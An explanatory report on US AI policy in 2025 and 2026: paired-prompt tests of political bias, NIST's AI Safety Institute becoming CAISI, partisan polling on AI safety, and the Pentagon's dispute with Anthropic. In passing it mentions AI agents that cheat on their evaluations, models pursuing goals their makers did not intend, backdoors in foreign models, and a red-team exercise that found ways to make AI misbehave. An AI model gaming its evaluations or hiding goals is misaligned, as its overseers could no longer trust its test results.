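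Vought also exempted agencies' work on general standards and methods for testing AI, the kind of work NIST does. (The administration's AI Action Plan dealt with NIST's standards separately.)

The direct effect on research is therefore small. The order may indirectly increase demand for research on political bias, because companies that want to sell to the government now have a reason to measure it. The Energy Department requires its contractors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". The department defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and mentions the government's duty to serve all citizens "equitably".

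A year earlier, NSF had used "biases" as a reason to review grants. A fairness researcher might therefore find it easier to sell an audit to a federal contractor than to defend the same audit in a grant proposal. But contractors may run the tests with their own staff, and they have to show their methods and results only to the department, if it asks, so little of this work may reach a journal.

### Measuring neutrality with paired prompts

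In the basic method, a tester gives a model two prompts that differ only in political side, and a grader, usually another AI model, judges whether the two answers are equally good. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the Act weakens healthcare.

The pair fails if, for example, the model answers the first prompt with three well-supported paragraphs and the second with four short bullet points and a warning that the claim is disputed. One failure might be chance, so the tester tests many topics, runs each prompt several times, and changes the order in which the grader sees the answers.

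Suppose the full test has 200 pairs of prompts, and the model refuses 4 of the 200 left-leaning prompts (2 percent) and 28 of the 200 right-leaning ones (14 percent). The overall refusal rate is 32 out of 400, or 8 percent, which looks unremarkable. It does not show the difference between the two groups, just as a single error rate for all callers would not show a gap between dialects.

Fairness researchers have long used the same technique to study how software treats people. They might ask a model to assess two loan applications with the same income, debts and credit history, but give the applicants names that suggest one is white and the other Black. Since everything else is the same, a consistent difference in the assessments must come from the name.

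The two tests differ in what counts as a correct result. In the loan test, the two assessments should be the same, and federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race. In the political test, the answers have to differ because the user asked for opposite arguments, so someone must judge whether they are equally good. The evidence is not always equally strong on both sides of a question. Federal laws against discrimination in lending and employment also generally don't cover political opinions.

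Suppose a model argued both for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, with equal confidence and detail. It would look even-handed but mislead the user, because the evidence is overwhelmingly against the claim. The two Unbiased AI Principles can therefore conflict, and the order has no rule for which should prevail.

A third kind of test avoids some of this difficulty. The tester asks the same factual question twice, once as a self-described Republican and once as a self-described Democrat. Both users should get the same facts. This is much closer to a fairness audit because it tests how the model treats people, not how well it argues for their views.

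A team that can run one of these tests can quickly learn to run the others, and much of the code would be the same. But findings from one test don't apply to the others. A model could be perfectly even-handed about healthcare policy and still give Black loan applicants worse assessments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Two leading AI companies published detailed political-bias tests within four months of the order. OpenAI published the first, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. The company wanted its test to imitate ordinary, open-ended conversations, and it tested only written answers, without web search.

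The test had about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. A grader checked the answers for five kinds of bias. Two of them were belittling the user's view and amplifying it, as AiNews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* explains.

OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When bias appeared, they most often gave their own opinion, covered one side better than the other, or responded with charged language. GPT-5 showed 30 percent less bias than earlier OpenAI models.

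OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics. If 1 percent of responses were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. The company also chose the definition of bias and graded the responses itself.

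Anthropic's test, published in November, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse). The grader judged whether a model treated both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and how often it refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent) and Grok 4 (96 percent) did slightly better, while GPT-5 (89 percent) and Meta's Llama 4 (66 percent) did worse.

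Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, so it graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts, as described in *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

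That disagreement is about what even-handedness means, and it could change a model's score considerably. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

Anthropic did at least publish its test, so others can run it and criticize it. But the two companies' headline numbers are not comparable, because OpenAI's 30 percent is an improvement over its own older models, while Anthropic's 94 percent is a share of pairs.

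### Training choices and signals

Anthropic had been publishing political-bias results for each new model since February 2025, five months before the order, and had worked on the problem for about a year before that. The order therefore didn't start this work, although Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's announcement as part of the fight over "woke AI". The order did give companies a stronger reason to advertise their neutrality, but it is unknown whether it changed how any company trains its models.

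If it did, that would affect researchers, because university teams often study models that companies have released. Suppose a developer removed some training examples meant to reduce racial stereotypes because it feared an agency would consider them ideological. A team that tested the model each year might see stereotypes increase without knowing why. GSA's clause would require the contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that increased bias, but would not require it to tell the researchers.

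The order could also affect what researchers propose to study. Its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and "systemic" was already one of the Senate staff's keywords. Since August 2025, political appointees have had to ensure that new grants match the president's priorities. An applicant who reads the order might reasonably conclude that a project on unconscious bias in chatbots is risky and one on political bias is not.

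But this effect would be very hard to separate from that of the January 2025 orders, which had led NSF to review and cancel grants before Trump signed this one.

### Should the government insist on neutral models?

Supporters say that taxpayers of both parties pay for these systems, so a veteran who asks a government chatbot about benefits shouldn't get an answer shaped by the politics of a company's unelected employees. The government sets requirements for everything from boots to aircraft, and accuracy is a reasonable requirement for a chatbot. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Gemini's pictures also showed that the problem was real.

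Critics generally accept the goal but doubt that anyone can write it into a contract. When GSA dropped most of the principles from its clause, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah". In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, she says the changes reflect how "unworkable" the requirement is. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose views they dislike.

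Supporters can reply that contracts often use open-ended terms such as "reasonable efforts", and that prompt pairs make neutrality more concrete than critics admit. This is a good answer if both parties know the test, but a much weaker one if the government keeps it secret, as GSA's June draft would have allowed.

Hickok makes almost the opposite objection, that the memo demands too little, because vendors choose their own tests and report their own scores, and complaints usually go to the company that made the model. Vought requires agencies to give employees a way to report violations, which partly answers the point about complaints, but the public has no equivalent. Supporters can also point out that GSA's final clause lets the government do its own testing.

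That would solve Hickok's problem but increase the risk of government pressure on speech. The government can usually decide what its own chatbots tell the public, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it can't use funding to control what recipients say outside the program it pays for. The order applies to how a company *develops* a model, and GSA's clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts in how they "design, train, and configure" one. A company could cheaply give the government a separate system prompt. Training a second model costs far more, so if officials demanded changes in training, the company might well make them for all its customers.

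Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even the pared-back clause leaves an official some room "to force the hand of a vendor", though much less than the earlier drafts did.

House Republicans made a similar argument in December 2024 about the Biden administration's efforts to reduce "harmful and biased outputs". The order's term, "ideological dogmas", is no clearer, and the government has since become a larger customer of AI companies.

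Supporters would answer that Biden's policies favored particular outcomes, while Trump's order requires neutrality. But officials still have to decide what counts as neutral, and the only dogma the order names as an example is one that Republicans oppose. OMB's version names none, so a Democratic administration could keep the wording and apply it to something else. Published tests run by people who work for neither the vendor nor the White House would make such abuse easier to detect under either party.

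## What changed when the federal AI institute dropped the word "safety"?

Federal agencies relabel their own work too, and the best-documented case is the AI Safety Institute at NIST. It was set up under Biden, after his October 2023 order on AI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, its purpose was to "advance the science of AI safety" and develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but the institute stayed open and has since been renamed twice. NIST and the White House also changed what it studies and how much it publishes, mostly not when it was renamed, so it is possible to check how much of the work changed with the name.

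### The agreement for research partners

The institute ran a consortium of more than 280 organizations, each of which signed a research agreement with NIST. In early March 2025, while the institute still had its original name, NIST sent members a new version of the agreement, and WIRED reported the changes.

Smith (2025) reports in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". This wording echoes a January 2025 order by Trump. The trade magazine B&T adds that NIST had previously encouraged partners to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new agreement also dropped any mention of tools for tracking misinformation and deepfakes.

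The accounts disagree about what NIST changed. Biometric Update, an industry news site, wrote that NIST had instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their own objectives. Smith and B&T, who both credit WIRED, say NIST changed its list of skills, and their version is probably correct. If NIST had told outside scientists to delete words from their objectives, it would have been interfering with their research plans rather than changing what it asks for.

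Even on the milder version, the new agreement narrowed the research. Under the old agreement, the call-center study's comparison of dialects could have counted as work on racial bias. It would be harder to count as work on "ideological bias," which usually means a political slant in a model's answers, because transcription software doesn't express opinions.

NIST may have started withholding work before Trump gave it any instructions. In August 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had never published its report on an October 2024 exercise in which outside researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. Unnamed sources told the magazine that the report was one of several AI documents NIST withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. If the sources are right, NIST was guessing what the new officials would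 dislike, much as grant applicants did later.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on June 3, 2025. In a May 27 speech quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had still talked about safety, saying people want a place to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?" On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word. Under a draft press release, the office would keep largely the same responsibilities.

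The final announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was more combative. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example, and the institute's published test of OpenAI's o1 had not involved political speech.

Several of the tasks he gave CAISI were familiar. It would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, write guidelines on security, and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Others were about international competition. CAISI would compare American and foreign models, search adversaries' systems for backdoors, and oppose foreign regulations that burden American companies.

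The word "demonstrable" could exclude a good deal. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps a beginner make a poison, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model will pursue goals its makers did not intend, which is a central concern of AI safety research. Lutnick's list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. But it doesn't forbid studying similar behavior in American models, and the center has since published a blog post about AI agents that cheat on their evaluations.

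Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, announced at the same time that it would no longer focus on bias or AI-fueled disinformation. In the United States, NIST narrowed its partners' research in March, but Lutnick did not rename the institute until June.

### The instruction on the risk framework

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise its 2023 risk framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted by Brookings, a think tank. The instruction was in the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy.

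Companies use the framework as a checklist, so some could stop considering an issue if its entry is deleted. A company whose chatbot answers questions about vaccines might still test it for accuracy, but the framework would no longer prompt the company to consider whether the chatbot spreads misinformation.

However, the instruction doesn't mention bias in general, so NIST could follow it exactly and still keep the framework's advice on managing "harmful bias". The plan is evidence of what the White House wanted removed, but only a comparison of the old and revised frameworks could show what NIST removed.

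### The consortium loses the word too

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. In the announcement, NIST said the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, described this as part of a "trend away from safety".

The consortium now has six task groups:

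- AI testing standards, which the group drafts for industry to develop further
- a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI
- gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation
- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)
- standard templates for documenting data, models and tests
- chemical and biological security

At least two of these, the toolkit and the group on chemical and biological security, are recognizably safety work. NIST is restarting the security group from the old consortium, so it had evidently lapsed.

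BENGAL is a joint project with IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models, so that intelligence analysts can rely on them. The words "bias" and "misinformation" caused trouble for NSF grant holders in 2025, but a year later NIST was using both to advertise a project for intelligence agencies. That project, however, deals with errors and false statements by a model, not false claims that people post online. The call-center study would not obviously fit unless an intelligence agency needed to transcribe the same dialects.

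NIST's documents differ on how much of the old program survived. NIST promised in its May announcement to continue "some" of the consortium's previous work, but two months later, in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, it promised to continue "much" of it. NIST also expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the consortium had been doing little.

The revised agreement restricts how members can describe the consortium in public. They may use only a set paragraph, which describes the aim as "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and must send NIST the draft of any outside article for clearance. A university that joins to work on safety therefore can't say in its own press release that the consortium works on safety.

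### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The next change of vocabulary came on September 29, 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The White House's stated reason was that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

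NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's new name and describes its mission. The wording of the center's six tasks is the same as in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and general references to NIST staff replace the name of one NIST laboratory.

NSF has retitled its AI page as well. The number of times "artificial intelligence" appears in federal documents will therefore fall sharply after September 2026, even if agencies fund the same research. A study of award abstracts that spans that date will have to search for both terms.

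### The work before and after

Testing for dangerous capabilities has continued under all three names. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce on the security risks of AI, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST has since added a note to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* saying that the group kept growing under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

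The clearest example of continuity is a chemistry project. In February 2025, before either renaming, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, agreed to work with the institute. The result was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that can be used for good or harm, released on October 28, 2026. It is meant to measure *uplift*, the amount of help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

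FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The government chose the subject of this work, which is AI safety research by any reasonable definition.

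The institute has also kept its agreements with developers, in revised form. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access to new models and joint research on safety risks and ways to reduce them. In 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives. The stated purpose is now to understand advanced capabilities and strengthen "AI security".

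| Activity | Under Biden | By late 2026 | Result | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Joint taskforce, tests of new models | Larger taskforce, new chemistry benchmark | Continued | NIST's taskforce page |
| Agreements with AI developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Three more companies, earlier terms renegotiated | Changed | CDO Magazine |
| Bias measurement | Bias by gender, race, age or wealth | "Ideological bias", and bias that affects intelligence analysis | Changed | B&T on the March 2025 agreement |
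| Synthetic-content labeling | A working group in the consortium | None of the six task groups | Dropped by the consortium | NIST's list of task groups |
| Foreign models | Not in the institute's stated purpose | A stated task, with evaluations of Chinese models | New | U.S. Department of Commerce |

The entry on synthetic content applies only to the consortium. Other parts of NIST may still work on labeling or detecting AI-generated images and recordings.

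The work on foreign models makes the change to bias measurement look more selective. CAISI's tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. In September 2025, it measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and it evaluated a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026, according to NIST. Federal scientists therefore still study how a model could mislead people about politics, at least when the model is Chinese. The same method would work equally well on American models. A supporter would say that a hostile government's propaganda is a national security problem and an American company's mistakes are not, which is a reasonable ground for evaluating the Chinese models first.

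CAISI's priorities have also moved toward promoting American technology. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: two on spreading the use of American AI at home and abroad, one on tracking competition with China, and two on security. CAISI's guidance documents nevertheless follow on from the institute's. In January 2025, the institute revised a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. CAISI then published a draft on benchmark tests, with comments due by March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another on November 24. Both newer drafts are about measuring models rather than managing risk.

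### Fewer reports and no permanent director

The largest recent change is in what CAISI makes public. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several people familiar with the matter that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

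*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that by November the center had "stopped publishing its research". That is a little too broad, because CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on June 16, after the reported order, and NIST lists the assessment on the center's page. The draft on uplift also appeared about two weeks after the article. But neither document shows how an American model performed. DualChem produced results for about 30 leading models, but Scale published them, not the center.

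There can be good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model helps with cyberattacks could also help an attacker choose one. But these reasons don't explain all of the secrecy. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 and had not released it by September, even though a testing procedure is usually less sensitive than the results.

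The center is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

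Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. If the center doesn't publish its findings, it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone has altered them.

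### Did the new name protect the work or remove part of it?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, reacted calmly when Lutnick announced the change. Writing for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described it as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". On this reading, "safety" had become a liability because it was associated with Biden's order, which the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal for imposing "radical left-wing ideas", and dropping the word let the administration keep an office it might otherwise have closed.

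Later events fit this reading well. The taskforce grew, more companies signed agreements, and Republicans have become some of the center's most useful supporters. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who helped lead the House task force on AI, sponsors a bill to write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced the bill in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

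The new name may not be why the office survived. If Axios's sources were right, the administration was ready in late May 2025 to keep both the office's duties and the word "safety". National security explains the office's survival at least as well, since officials of either party would want to know whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School excerpted, reads the change the opposite way, calling it "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. He is right about the priorities. Lutnick's list and the March 2026 presentation both emphasize competition and American technology, which the institute had not been set up to promote.

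The institute lost part of its mission, but mostly not because of the name change. NIST cut demographic bias and deepfakes from its agreement with partners in March 2025, when the office was still called the AI Safety Institute. The reported halt to publishing came a year after Lutnick's announcement and did not accompany a renaming. The most conspicuous renaming, in September 2026, did not change the center's tasks.

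The June 2025 change is best described as a reframing, since the center continued much of its technical work but justified it by security and competition. This justification suited researchers who study weapons and cyberattacks, because their work already had a national security purpose. It was much less useful to researchers who compare how software treats different groups of Americans, because they do so mainly out of concern for fairness.

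## Are voters and politicians divided by party over AI safety?

Democratic and Republican voters give similar answers to most questions about dangerous AI. Politicians disagree more, but the sharpest dispute is among Republicans. The White House wants few rules for AI companies, while some Republicans in Congress and the states want more.

### What voters tell pollsters

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Half of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. The question doesn't separate people who fear for their jobs from people who fear a catastrophe.

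The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for its report *The AI Safety Majority*. It found that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports that 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI.

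These percentages are probably too high, because the poll asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and many people will agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. That habit should affect both parties about equally, so the small gap between them is more believable than the percentages themselves.

Polls that mention a tradeoff find somewhat more disagreement between the parties. Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 and found that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Change Research asked about stricter rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Republicans were clearly more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted the rules than didn't.

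The size of the partisan gap on AI regulation in general depends on the question asked. In March 2026, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 citizens how much the government had done to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent answered "too little", including 77 percent of Democrats but only 53 percent of Republicans, as reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The most likely reason for the larger gap is that answering Annenberg's question involves grading a government led by Donald Trump.

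For *National AI Toplines* (2025), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters which of two possible worries concerned them more, first about regulating AI and then about regulating business in general. The parties differed by at most 9 points on AI, but by as much as 40 on business in general.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
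| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Distrust AI companies "to adequately prioritize safety" | 78% | 58% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% |
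| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Want a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |

The parties disagree most about who should regulate AI. In a March 2025 Pew survey of about 3,600 people, described by Mahoning Matters, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with about a third of Republicans. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

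The partisan gap is even larger when a question names politicians. The Brighter Side of News reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was still about ten points smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy.

### Would a different word change the answer?

None of the polls above randomly varied the stated purpose of a policy, which would help show whether the word "safety" itself puts Republicans off. A pollster could describe the same policy, such as government testing of new models, to everyone, but tell a random third of the sample that it was for safety, another third that it was for security and the rest that it was for fairness. Any difference between the groups would then come from the label.

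In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release, according to Tech.co. Support for a "formal review process" before release was 76 percent among Democrats and 64 percent among Republicans, the Miami Herald reported. The word "safety" did not seem to bother Republicans, but "formal review" may have sounded to them like bureaucracy. This is weak evidence, because the two questions describe different policies. Also, if about 350 respondents belonged to each party, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be almost 7 points.

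Two academic surveys are relevant, but neither tested how people respond to the same goal under two names, which is what a researcher who relabels a grant wants to know. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) asked Germans and Americans about several goals for controlling what AI systems produce. The researchers predicted that Republicans would accept controls for safety more readily than controls to reduce bias, but those are two different goals. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed AI rules, which changed their substance and not just their wording. On average, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and their political ideology did not predict whether they supported regulation.

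### The White House and its Republican critics

Vice President JD Vance set the administration's tone at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and not become a tool for censorship.

Vance did not dismiss every safety concern. His best argument was that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or protect the company from smaller competitors.

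In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring the public into accepting rules that would hurt startups. He also accused it of using Democratic states to bring in "woke" AI rules. The concern about regulatory capture is reasonable, because rules can favor large companies whatever their supporters intend. But the California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed the month before puts its main duties on the largest developers, so it would be a poor way to hurt startups.

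Many Republicans did not follow the White House. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, whose staff had compiled the grant database, led the push for the ban in the Senate, where complying with it became a condition for receiving certain federal money. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz but then turned against it, saying it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

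Senators agreed less than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clear he had lost, and many opponents of the ban cared more about children, artists or states' rights than about catastrophic risk. The vote shows that Republican senators would not defend a ban on state AI laws, but not that they support AI safety research.

Other Republicans have taken up catastrophic risk. In September 2025 Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers to submit the most advanced models to a federal testing program before release. The tests would cover risks such as loss of control and use in weapons.

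The dispute has continued in the states. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and backed an AI "bill of rights" that failed. In Utah, the administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters don't accept that having no AI regulation at all would be best.

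Local Republican officials had moved in the same direction earlier. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023 among local Republican officials, and from 75 to 84 percent among local Democratic officials.

The administration has since accepted limited testing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models voluntarily so the government could check them for security risks, according to the Miami Herald.

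### Democrats who stress discrimination and Democrats who stress catastrophe

Most Democrats who work on AI want more regulation, but they are concerned about different harms. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts sponsors the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require independent audits of algorithms that affect decisions such as hiring, housing and lending. The call-center study would fit easily into his agenda.

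Scott Wiener, a California state senator, focuses on the largest models. He wrote the California law that Anthropic endorsed, which requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. The law is aimed at harms such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, and it overlaps little with Markey's bill, which is aimed at harms such as software rejecting a job applicant because of her race.

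Democrats also disagree about how strictly to regulate the AI industry over catastrophic risk. In 2024 Wiener's stricter first bill passed the legislature, but Nancy Pelosi opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed the milder version in September 2025.

Bills on catastrophic AI risk have attracted sponsors from both parties, as the one by Hawley and Blumenthal shows. Efforts to prevent algorithmic discrimination have appealed less to Republicans. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results.

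### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most openly partisan attack on AI safety so far targeted a company. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall it told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

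On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a designation that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

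The government's argument is serious because voters elect a president to command the armed forces and did not elect Anthropic's executives. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That is a reason for the department to buy from another vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. It doesn't explain why other military suppliers, such as a boot maker, should have to stop using Claude for their own accounting.

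The partisan labels also fit the two limits badly. Many conservatives distrust government surveillance. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the libertarian Cato Institute, the free speech group FIRE, retired military officers and Ball among Anthropic's supporters in court. The company did have connections that critics could point to, and a Fox News headline about its "Democratic ties" appears in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

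Because Hegseth relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts have disagreed.

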